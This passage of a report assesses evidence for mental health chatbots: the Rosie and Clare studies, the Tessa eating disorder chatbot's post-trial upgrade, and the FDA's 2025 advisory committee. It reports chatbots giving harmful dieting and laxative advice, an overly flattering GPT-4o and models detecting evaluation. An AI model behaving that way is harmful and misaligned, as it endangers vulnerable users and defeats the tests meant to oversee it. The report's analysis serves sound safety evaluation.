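points, more than Therabot's users did. The data on use don't support this possibility, though. Participants who used Rosie more slept half an hour longer but scored 1.63 points higher for anxiety than those who used it less. That doesn't show that Rosie made them anxious, since anxious mothers may simply have had more questions.

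A better explanation for the null result is that most participants had few symptoms at the start. The median score was 3 out of 27 for depression (on the PHQ-9) and 2 out of 21 for anxiety. So at least half of the participants could not have improved by 3.5 points on the PHQ-9, the difference in the Therabot trial, even if all their symptoms had disappeared. Participants in an earlier pilot, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, also started with low scores, and the pilot found no significant difference between Rosie and a book club.

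*Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* describes a tool that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development rather than providing therapy. A correct answer about a baby's rash may be useful without affecting the mother's depression score a year later. That pilot also had human backup, with a clinical social worker contacting the mother within 24 hours when Rosie detected a possible emergency.

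The next table compares the results for depression. Negative numbers mean that the first group in the comparison did better.

| Comparison | Participants | Measured after | Difference in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot and waiting list | Adults with clinical symptoms | 4 weeks | −3.5 |
| ChatMind and questionnaires only | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | −2.7 |
| ChatGPT and questionnaires only | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | −2.5 |
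| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | −0.2 |
| AI platform and waiting list | Distressed students | 12 weeks | −2.0 |
| Rosie and children's books | Pregnant women and new mothers, mostly with few symptoms | 12 months | −0.2 |

The two smallest differences come from the two comparisons in which both groups received something. The Rosie trial also had the healthiest participants, the longest wait before measurement and a chatbot with a different purpose, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from giving the comparison group a book club. The researchers think the book club may have narrowed the gap because its members could also have contact with the study's staff.

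The Rosie trial's main result was disappointing, but the trial is still useful evidence about safety. Any average harm after a year was probably smaller than 0.6 points on the depression score and 1 point on the anxiety score. Low starting scores don't weaken this finding much, because the scores had plenty of room to get worse. The trial is less reassuring about moderate to severe depression, which was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group. The interval ran from 0.70 to 2.36, so Rosie might have prevented almost a third of these cases or more than doubled them.

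Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group also reported 40% more pregnancy complications. The researchers treat this as a lead for further study because it did not appear when they analysed all the surveys together. One of their explanations is that women who could ask Rosie about symptoms became better at noticing them. If so, a chatbot that helped patients notice symptoms could look harmful in a trial that relied on their reports.

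### Clare and the 94% who left

Trials can pay and remind people to take part, but users of a commercial app have no such reason to stay. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed people who had signed up for Clare, a chatbot that offers CBT and mindfulness exercises by phone call or text. Of 348 people who actively used it, 53 were still using it and answering questionnaires after four weeks, and only 21 after eight, so 94% were missing from the final measurement.

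Among those who stayed, life satisfaction rose by 6.23 points on a scale from 5 to 35 between the start and week four. Stress and social anxiety fell, but loneliness rose slightly. Schäfer and colleagues warn that nobody can attribute these changes to Clare, because the study had no control group and dropout was not random.

Their data show how much attrition can distort a result. The PHQ-4 combines the two-question scales for depression and anxiety into a score from 0 to 12. The 21 people in the eight-week sample improved by an average of 1.19 points, from 5.05 to 3.86. The 53 people in the four-week sample had started with an average of 6.25, so comparing that average with the final 3.86 would suggest an improvement of 2.39 points. About half of that apparent improvement occurred because people with worse initial symptoms had left the sample.

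Following the same 21 people throughout removes that error, but still says nothing about the 327 who left. Some may have felt better and no longer needed Clare, while others may have found it useless or got worse. The four-week gain in life satisfaction comes from 52 people with complete answers. If the other 296 active users had each lost just 1.1 points, the average change for everyone would have been zero:

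52 × 6.23 / 296 ≈ 1.1

The study does not rule out such a small decline. Even among the 21 who stayed, life satisfaction rose from 19.5 to 24.9 by week four, then fell to 21.7.

People who were more distressed or lonelier at the start used Clare less afterwards. This is a problem for judging safety because the users most at risk are the most likely to have missing outcomes. The analysis rules made this worse by excluding anyone who reported suicidality at the start or during follow-up. Schäfer and colleagues report that no participant had to be withdrawn for safety reasons, so the rule may have changed nothing here. But if a chatbot did make people suicidal, the same rule would remove them from the results.

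Clare's automated system identified no cases of suicidality or self-harm among its users, whereas Therabot's staff made 15 safety contacts in a group less than a third the size. Clare's users may have had less to disclose, or less opportunity to disclose it, since even those who stayed for four weeks sent an average of only 24 messages in that time. The system may also have missed cases. Two members of the research team read transcripts twice a week and found no dangerous failures, but they did not measure how often the system overlooked a risk.

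The alliance scores are also hard to interpret. In the first days, Clare's users gave an average of 3.76 out of 5, which counts as a strong alliance. Users who remained after four weeks had given an average of 3.20 in those first days, and those who stayed for eight weeks had given 2.91. Users who felt closest to Clare at first were apparently no more likely to stay. But in the student trial, a stronger alliance went with more use, and more use with greater improvement. A good early alliance score therefore doesn't reliably predict who will keep using a chatbot, let alone who will recover.

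Attrition also matters because engagement can be read both as a dose of treatment and as a warning sign of dependence. Among those who stayed, Clare's users made an average of 1.8 calls in the first week and 0.4 in the fourth. With so little use, few of them can have become dependent on Clare or received much treatment.

### What the 16 per cent figure counts

Writers often claim that only 16% of chatbots built on large language models have gone through rigorous clinical testing. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, an April 2026 preprint, cites the figure, and SmarterArticles traced it from there to a review by Hua, Siddals, Torous and colleagues in World Psychiatry (2025). The review sorted 160 studies of mental health chatbots, published from 2020 to 2024, into three stages of testing: whether the technology works, whether people will use it, and whether their symptoms improve.

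Of the studies of chatbots based on large language models, 16% had reached the third stage and 77% were at the first. Across all studies in the review, including those of older chatbots with scripted replies, 47% had tested symptoms. The 16% is a share of published studies, though people often cite it as a share of chatbots.

The share of studies that tested symptoms can differ a lot from the share of chatbots that have had a clinical trial. If one chatbot is the subject of five laboratory studies and one clinical trial, only 17% of the studies tested symptoms, but the chatbot has had a trial. Among chatbots that researchers have studied, the share with a clinical trial could therefore be higher than 16%. Among all those that people use for their mental health, it is almost certainly lower, as SmarterArticles points out, because most commercial apps never appear in an academic journal.

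The figure is also out of date because the review stopped at the end of 2024, before the Therabot, student, ChatMind and Rosie trials came out. Randomised trials of chatbots in general are no longer rare. A March 2026 review by Sohn and colleagues, also cited by SmarterArticles, pooled 39 of them and found a modest average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations for both depression and anxiety. However, 35 of the 39 had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew they were getting the chatbot.

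A chatbot that reaches the third stage hasn't necessarily passed a safety test. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored adverse events, though it adds that newer studies have begun to do so. Staff stepped in 28 times during the Therabot trial, and participants' average depression score would have fallen by about the same amount if nobody had recorded those interventions.

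## Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot that changed after its trial

A clinical trial tests only the software that its participants used. Tessa, a chatbot designed to prevent eating disorders, did well in a randomised trial with six months of follow-up, but in 2023 a later version gave weight-loss tips to visitors to an eating disorders charity's website. The case is too old to be a good guide to how current chatbots answer questions about food, but it shows that a chatbot with good outcome evidence can still give unsafe replies.

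### The trial

Tessa took users through Body Positive, a course of eight conversations based on CBT, on subjects such as advertising, exercise and critical comments about their bodies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues wrote Tessa's replies in advance. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, ran the software. An earlier online version had worked better with a human moderator, but moderators were too expensive to provide for large numbers of people, and the researchers hoped a chatbot could supply some of the same encouragement.

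*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the trial. The 700 participants were women at high risk of an eating disorder, with an average age of 21. The researchers randomly assigned 352 to Tessa and 348 to a waiting list, according to MDedge, a medical news site. The numbers in the first two rows of the table are in standard deviations, and negative ones favour Tessa.

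| Tessa compared with the waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Eating disorder symptoms overall | −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Odds ratio for staying free of an eating disorder (95% interval) | 2.37 (1.37–4.11) | 2.13 (1.26–3.59) |
| Belief in a thin ideal, depression, anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |

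The effect on weight and shape concerns was small. If the changes follow a bell curve, a random Tessa user improved more than a random woman on the waiting list about 55% of the time. The odds ratios for eating disorders are more striking. If 10% of the waiting list had an eating disorder after six months, an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean that only about 5% of the Tessa group did. It is odd that Tessa had such a large effect on illness and such a small one on the concerns that are supposed to lead to it. The researchers wrote only that Tessa "may" reduce new cases.

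The waiting list is a weak comparison, as it was for Therabot. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist, told MDedge that comparing Tessa with a waiting list can't show how it compares with other interventions. Still, Tessa's trial was more than three times the size of Therabot's and followed people for longer.

### Weight-loss advice on a charity's website

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had helped fund Tessa, put the chatbot on its website in February 2022, two months after the trial was published. Fitzsimmons-Craft called this the fastest move from research to practice she had ever seen.

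In March 2023, four days after the staff of its telephone and online helpline formally announced a union, NEDA told them it would close the service. NEDA denied any connection. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Staff could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply could take 6 to 11 days. NEDA's board chair told staff to expect a "transition to Tessa", but its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline.

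In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned and to lose one to two pounds a week. Global News reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got some of the same advice when she tested Tessa. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

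### What had changed in the software

NEDA at first blamed outsiders, telling Cheddar News that somebody had hacked Tessa. Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% as "bad actors" tried to trick the chatbot. Fitzsimmons-Craft told WIRED that she didn't know how the advice had got into Tessa (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023). After reading Maxwell's conversation, she suspected that a feature resembling ChatGPT was involved, according to KATC's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*.

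Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, then said that during 2022 the company had upgraded its chatbots, including Tessa, with a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The upgraded Tessa could compose its own replies, unlike the scripted version in the trial. The new version had therefore been running for at least five months when NEDA withdrew it.

Rauws and Thompson agree that the software changed but disagree about whether NEDA had accepted the change. Rauws told NPR that NEDA's contract covered it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Thompson replied that Cass had never informed NEDA of the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers came with disclaimers. For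 example, the weight-loss advice included a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider.

The upgrade doesn't clearly explain every complaint. In October 2022 NEDA had forwarded screenshots in which Tessa urged the head of another eating disorders charity to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. Rauws said that reply came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

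Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that even the original Tessa was not truly scripted, because it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative. In their example, a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. But that reply was prewritten, and Tessa's developers used the algorithm to correct it. Sorting messages to pick a prewritten reply also can't produce a new diet plan. Sharp and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that a chatbot's results may no longer hold after a software upgrade.

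### What the trial did and didn't cover

No trial had tested the version of Tessa that gave the advice. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, therefore misplaces the fault when it cites the episode as evidence that a chatbot can go wrong even after validation in randomised trials. Relying on the earlier result meant using one version's outcomes as a surrogate for another's without checking that the two would match.

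The users also differed. The researchers had designed Tessa for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk, and they referred anyone who already seemed to have an eating disorder to other services. MDedge reported that NEDA would also offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder, but The Wall Street Journal reported that it would not. In practice, Maxwell, Conason and journalists could all open Tessa and ask it questions.

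Supervision had probably changed too. While developing Tessa, the researchers read its conversations at least once a month and could rewrite its replies. Cass ran the software on NEDA's website, and NEDA believed it was still a closed system, which would have made regular checks seem less urgent.

The trial also compared Tessa only with waiting, and found Tessa better. Nobody had tested whether people would do as well with Tessa as with a person. That comparison became important in 2023, because people who contacted NEDA had previously been able to talk to a person, even if they sometimes waited a week.

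### What readers of the replies could have found

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven of Tessa's developers reviewed more than 150,000 messages over six months. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa sent a scripted reply congratulating her on her hard work. The team replaced this with a neutral thank-you, but the new reply still did not address her plan not to eat.

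The review took no more than 60 hours, or one hour for every 2,500 messages. Thompson told VentureBeat that Tessa had gone "off messaging" in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25. If that rate is right, a random sample of 3,000 messages would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such message, and would have taken about an hour and a quarter to read. The rate may have been lower before the publicity, when fewer visitors were asking about weight loss. But a tester who asked about weight loss directly would not have needed a sample, since Maxwell found the problem in one conversation.

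A follow-up study would have taken at least six months and would probably have missed the problem. NEDA counted 5,289 Tessa users. Even if each of the 25 messages had made a different person ill, the rate of illness among all users would have risen by only about half a percentage point. Nobody followed up the people who received the advice, so we don't know whether it made anyone ill. NEDA was still right to act on the replies alone, because more people would have received the same advice while it waited for proof.

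The 0.1% rate is close to that in the UK trial, where researchers judged 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies potentially harmful and described the advice as largely safe. On a website for people with eating disorders, a similar rate was enough for the chatbot to be withdrawn. Tessa's advice would also have looked ordinary to many graders. Maxwell said it "might sound benign to the general listener", and a grader who gives credit for recommending a professional could have rewarded the disclaimer.

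So the reader has to know whom the chatbot is for. GeekWire describes a 2026 benchmark in which a user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie. The model praised this as a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), by Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, a clinician specialising in eating disorders rated 268 replies from three small open-weight models released in 2024. She rated up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests unsafe, and 68.2% in risky contexts, such as when the user disclosed an eating disorder. She co-wrote the paper and was the only rater, so another specialist might have rated some replies differently.

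More than a year before Tessa was withdrawn, Chan and colleagues recommended that developers keep reading transcripts even after they consider a chatbot finished. They had learned that a fix can cause a new problem. After they added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID, some people could no longer unsubscribe.

### Models change faster than trials

Cass made one major change to Tessa that became public. Developers of general-purpose chatbots make such changes routinely. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days later, on 1 September. At that pace, a company would replace its model twice before the first participant in a trial like Tessa's reached the six-month follow-up. Recruitment, analysis and publication add more time. The trial of Rosie took three years from first enrolment to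 publication.

A model can also change without getting a new name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Identifying primes is very different from giving psychological advice, but the example shows that "GPT-4" in a paper's title may not identify which version the researchers tested. Sometimes only the app changes. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* notes that an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o appeared in ChatGPT but never in the interface for programmers, so tests run through that interface would have missed it.

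Studies of replies can also be out of date by the time a journal publishes them. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of questions about eating and weight, appeared in December 2025 but had tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude Instant nearly two years earlier. The speed of testing replies benefits people who can run a test and act on it the same week, usually the developer or the organisation offering the chatbot.

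### Keeping the evidence up to date

Researchers could try to learn what a family of models has in common, so that a trial's result still applies after the tested version changes. Zhang's letter criticised a review that had pooled studies of different versions. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) answered in *Authors' Reply* that treatments in pooled health studies are rarely identical, and that they had grouped the models as closely as the original papers allowed. Their answer is reasonable for broad effects on people, since the main findings of the UK trial held for all three models it tested and may well hold for the next one.

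Relying on tests of an earlier model is much riskier for specific faults, because a new model can have faults that its predecessor lacked, as GPT-5 did in CounselBench. Tessa kept the same name, operator and course, but still began giving advice that its developers would never have written.

Another approach is to repeat reply tests at every update and outcome studies at longer intervals. Developers already repeat the reply tests. OpenAI ran its mental health tests for an August 2026 update with the models at their lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use them. Anthropic now tests for disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm, according to *Section 8*, a summary of one of its 2026 system cards. For the outcome studies, a developer could enrol a new group of users every few months, randomly delay access for some of them, and record which version each person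 used.

This would have protected Tessa's users better than another trial, but only if NEDA had known there was an update to test. An organisation that offers somebody else's chatbot therefore needs a contract that requires notice of every change, and should regularly run its own test questions in case it isn't notified. The tests would also miss an update that makes a chatbot more appealing without making any reply worse, and users may spend months with it before the next outcome study. Developers could reduce this risk by starting a new study early whenever people's hours of use change sharply.

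The remaining option is to freeze a version for clinical use. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests running an open model on one's own computers, where no outside company can alter it. Scripted chatbots are even easier to keep unchanged, and researchers are still developing them for eating disorders. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of one, and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who used another after its public release.

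Freezing a chatbot keeps the evidence valid for the people and the supervision in its trial, but also preserves the chatbot's faults. A clinic that had frozen GPT-4o in 2024 would now be using a model that reinforced delusions far more often than its successors in Transluce's tests. Patients might also leave a dated chatbot for a newer one that nobody has tested on them. Freezing therefore makes most sense for a product that has a narrow purpose and has been tested in a trial, as long as its operator can still correct a dangerous reply. Regulators have rules about which corrections need a new review.

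A frozen version also needs checking, since NEDA mistakenly thought it had one. The original Tessa's replies came from a finite list, so a short program could have compared every outgoing message with that list and alerted NEDA to the first one that wasn't on it.

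## What a medical regulator asks for: the FDA advisory committee of November 2025

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the chatbot is safe and effective. It may not have to if it sells the same chatbot for managing stress. On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence it should require for mental health products built on generative AI. The members wanted much more evidence than good replies. The agenda did not include the general-purpose chatbots that most people use.

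### Where wellness ends and treatment begins

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the agency can infer that intention from the maker's claims, the product's design or how the maker distributes it.

Gioia Guerrieri, a psychiatrist at the FDA, gave the committee three examples of how the agency treats mental health apps (transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). An app that sends daily motivational tips for reducing stress is not a medical device. An app that teaches a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder is a device, but the FDA considers the risk low and doesn't enforce its rules. An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs FDA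 review before it goes on sale.

In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026). A company may claim that its product helps people relax, manage stress or feel better about themselves, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It may mention a disorder if it promises only a healthier lifestyle, for instance by saying that an app for tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". The FDA adds that being covered by this policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

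The policy covers only low-risk products, but the FDA's examples of risky ones are physical, such as sunlamps, implants and lasers. None resembles a chatbot that encourages dependence or agrees with a delusion. The FDA also tells companies to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type. It regulates computerised behavioural therapy, so it would have some grounds to act against a "wellness" chatbot that conducts therapy.

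ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI offers it for almost any task, and a user who treats it as a therapist doesn't change what OpenAI intends it for. Specialised products can also stay outside the rules. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues write in *Mindbench.ai* (2025) that developers of most mental health apps avoided regulation by calling them wellness tools. Many companies now offer AI "therapy" while denying in the fine print that they provide clinical services.

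Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, defended the wellness category at the meeting. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he asked the committee to affirm that generative wellness products can remain low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that the categories overlap because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The study of 20,000 real conversations with Ash supports her argument, since its reported failure rates imply that a model judge flagged about 800 of them for possible suicide or self-harm.

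### Five versions of an invented product

The committee discussed a hypothetical product based on a large language model. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the product's intended patient as an adult with major depression who is often tearful under growing stress. The patient has refused therapy but is willing to try software. The FDA then asked how the members' answers would change if the company sold the product more widely.

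| Version of the product | What members wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression, who use it alone at home | A better comparison than a waiting list, measures beyond the PHQ-9, trials with clinician oversight first |
| Sold without prescription to people already diagnosed | Mild depression only, results as good as with supervision, long-term safety data |
| Sold without prescription, diagnoses and treats depression itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, checks for other illnesses, extensive randomised trials |
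| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | The strongest evidence of all, after years of research and development |
| Prescribed to people aged 21 or younger | Large trials run by child specialists, continuous clinician oversight, limits on use |

The committee only advises the FDA, so none of this is a legal requirement.

### Evidence before release

One of the FDA's questions, central to the dispute over reply ratings, was whether benchmarks or evaluations by models could be an alternative way to demonstrate benefits and risks. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist at Emory University, answered that they should complement clinical evidence, not replace it. She liked the idea of using simulated users to explore unusual cases, but warned that today's models can to some extent detect when they are being evaluated.

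Several members wanted evidence beyond a fall in PHQ-9 scores. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, preferred evidence that patients could again do things that mattered to them. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist at Cedars-Sinai, wanted researchers to look for side effects such as psychosis, isolation and the loss of friends, as they would in a drug trial. He said many studies he had seen didn't look for these. The committee also asked for false-negative rates, the share of real emergencies that the product misses.

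Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, objected to using a waiting list as the comparison because it makes a treatment look better than it is. He suggested giving the comparison group a basic app with wellness advice, so that people wouldn't necessarily know which version they had. Torous proposed several comparisons, including no treatment, a mindfulness app and a chatbot that talks about the weather. The UK trial of GPT-4o's advice used a comparison similar to the weather chatbot, a chat about hobbies. The FDA favours a sham product that matches the real one except for its therapeutic element, because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo.

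Such a sham is hard to design for a chatbot because nobody knows which element is therapeutic. If people improve mainly because they feel listened to, a friendly sham will help them too, and the trial will show little difference between the two groups. The company could not then claim that its therapy works, but some patients might be better off with the chatbot than with nothing. An untreated third group, as in Torous's list, would show whether they are.

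A stronger comparison also requires a larger trial. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the difference between the groups. If σ is 6 points on the PHQ-9, a trial needs about 47 people per group to detect a 3.5-point advantage over a waiting list. If half of that advantage disappears against an active control, it needs about 188.

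The committee members didn't specify how long follow-up should last for the prescription product. Torous complained that much of the existing research shows only that people who used something for two days felt better on the third. Dorsey wanted "years of safety data across thousands of individuals" for a product sold without a prescription.

Even that might not rule out the rarest harms. If 5,000 people used the product for two years and none died by suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 3 deaths per 10,000 people a year, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean test conversations. That is about twice the rate in the general US population. A company could therefore meet Dorsey's demand and still need to watch for suicides after release.

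### Suicide risk and human oversight

Torous wanted the FDA to assume that someone will die if a chatbot gives the wrong information, and to make each developer prove otherwise for its product. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist at Mental Health America, asked for a single button that connects the user to human help, provided by the developer so that it doesn't depend on state-funded phone lines. She also worried that a system that screens only for the most acute danger would miss people who injure themselves without wanting to die, as happened three times with Ash.

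Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, thought patients should agree on a crisis plan with their doctor in advance, since someone in distress may be unable to deal with a hotline number that suddenly appears. She also wanted users to know whether pressing the button would cost them $20.

The members disagreed somewhat about whom to study. Jackson wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, because companies often leave out people with complicated cases who will later use the product. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, would restrict non-prescription sale to people scoring below 10 on the PHQ-9. For the version that makes its own diagnoses, he would leave out anyone with suicidal thoughts. A company could satisfy both members by including high-risk patients in supervised trials but not selling them the non-prescription version. It would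 still need evidence about what happens when those patients use it anyway, since a depressed person can easily understate their symptoms on a questionnaire.

Dorsey recommended testing the product first with a clinician overseeing its use, then perhaps without one. Comparing the results would show how much of the safety comes from the clinician, which the Therabot trial could not show. Torous warned against a token clinician who watches a dashboard for 5 million patients.

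### Monitoring and approved changes

Members wanted companies to track use and symptoms together after release. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, expected too little use to have no effect, a moderate amount to help and a great deal to do harm. Jackson wanted the label to warn about overuse, as medicine labels do. Determining how much use is too much would require trials that assign people different amounts.

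Members also wondered who would report harm. Doctors report many of the problems caused by drugs, but a person using a chatbot at home may have no doctor watching. Dorsey suggested a place in the app where patients could report problems to the FDA or to clinicians. He also feared that a company might change its app after a 12-week trial to make people spend more time on it. He pointed out that after a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, regulators would want to know that patients were still getting fluoxetine.

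The FDA has a procedure for such updates, called the predetermined change control plan. In it, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

A hypothetical company plans to retrain its chatbot's suicide detector every three months. The plan requires each new version to recognise at least 980 of 1,000 test emergencies without raising more false alarms. The company can release versions that meet these requirements without applying again, but it has to submit a new application if it also wants to treat anxiety, which the plan doesn't mention.

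This is much harder for a chatbot that writes its own replies. The FDA has asked how specific the planned changes must be and what limits should apply to automatic updates. Torous noted that many therapy chatbots are built around a large company's model, so either the chatbot or the underlying model can change. Liran gave the example of the overly flattering version of GPT-4o, which would have reached the patients of any therapy company that always used the latest model.

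Under a change plan, the company supports the original product with a trial and its updates with tests of the replies or detectors. The FDA would be relying on a surrogate endpoint, but only to judge limited changes to a product already tested on people, which is easier to defend than relying on replies from the start. But after ten small updates the product may have little in common with the one in the trial, so a plan should also state when the company must measure outcomes again.

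Members and speakers disagreed about who should check the products. Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's co-developer, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their process. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine the risk of a product drifting before authorising it, because he thought the agency too often approves first and investigates later.

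### Developments in 2026

The FDA has not yet applied this advice to a real product. As of 29 September 2026, its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorisations but included no generative product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app company. In July the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, but the program is not conversational AI.

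On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician would rank high on both. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but warns that a badly calibrated version could delay patients' access or discourage investment.

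Lawyers have raised a different problem. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. By November patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The FDA may also be relaxing when companies must supply evidence. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a short news item, describes the government as letting companies release medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later. If a mental health chatbot were released this way, monitoring would have to catch harms that a trial might have revealed beforehand.

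Some states have acted without waiting for the FDA. The law firm Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) connected the meeting's topic to growing attention from states and the federal government. Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy in August 2025. New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for suicidal users since November 2025, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

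The New York and California laws apply whether or not a company makes a medical claim, which closes part of the gap in the device rules. But a count of referrals doesn't measure what happened to users afterward, including whether anyone called. If the count doubles, more users may be in danger, the detector may have improved, or it may be raising more false alarms.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also first considers a product's intended purpose, so a general chatbot can fall outside its device rules. In 2023, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, recommended several older digital therapies for depression and anxiety, to be used with a therapist's support while their makers collected more evidence.

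### Evidence matched to the claim

The committee's advice fits a scheme in which each claim about a chatbot needs its own evidence:

| Stage | Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Expert ratings, benchmarks, simulated users | Dangerous replies are rare in the situations tested |
| Supervised pilot | A few hundred users, with clinicians reading along | People like these can use it under this supervision without frequent harm |
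| Randomised trial | Active control, symptoms and daily functioning, months of follow-up | It treats this condition better than the comparison |
| After release | Use, dependence, symptoms and reported harms, recorded by version | The earlier findings still hold for current users |

In a compatible 2024 proposal, Elizabeth Stade and colleagues suggested that developers move from AI that assists therapists towards AI that works alone, as carmakers do with self-driving. They also suggested that evaluators put risk and safety before effectiveness.

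Dwyer and colleagues built MindBench.ai for the stage before release, working with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US patients' and families' organisation. The platform combines a profile of each tool with tests of its performance. For the profile, the team kept 48 of the 105 questions in its older database of mental health apps, on subjects such as privacy. It added 59 questions about language models, including their version management and memory of conversations.

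One of its tests uses a questionnaire on responding to suicidal people, for which experts have scored possible replies. In one item, a client says their thoughts are too terrible to tell anybody. The experts gave an average score of −2.14 to a reply in which the helper claims to be a trained, objective professional, and 2.14 to one that acknowledges how frightening the thoughts seem. The platform also records how much the experts disagreed, and users can see this.

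MindBench.ai can rerun its tests automatically, which suits models that change every few months. But in this format the model scores replies that somebody else wrote, and a model that scores replies accurately may not write good ones. The platform therefore supports a narrower claim than Transluce's simulated conversations, and neither can replace the later stages.

A pilot in which none of 300 people is seriously harmed rules out only rates of serious harm above about 1%. That may be enough to start a larger trial with clinicians on call, but not to give the chatbot to a million people without them.

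### Cost, delay and privacy

Small companies may be unable to afford all this. Jackson acknowledged the burden, and Tom Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, worried that nobody would get through the approval process with so many outcomes to measure. He suggested postponing some of the measurements until after release, when a company might have to collect them for 10% of its cases each year. Others at the meeting proposed a national registry to track long-term outcomes, which would save each company from building its own. The staged scheme also limits the cost, because a company that doesn't claim to treat anything would not need a treatment trial.

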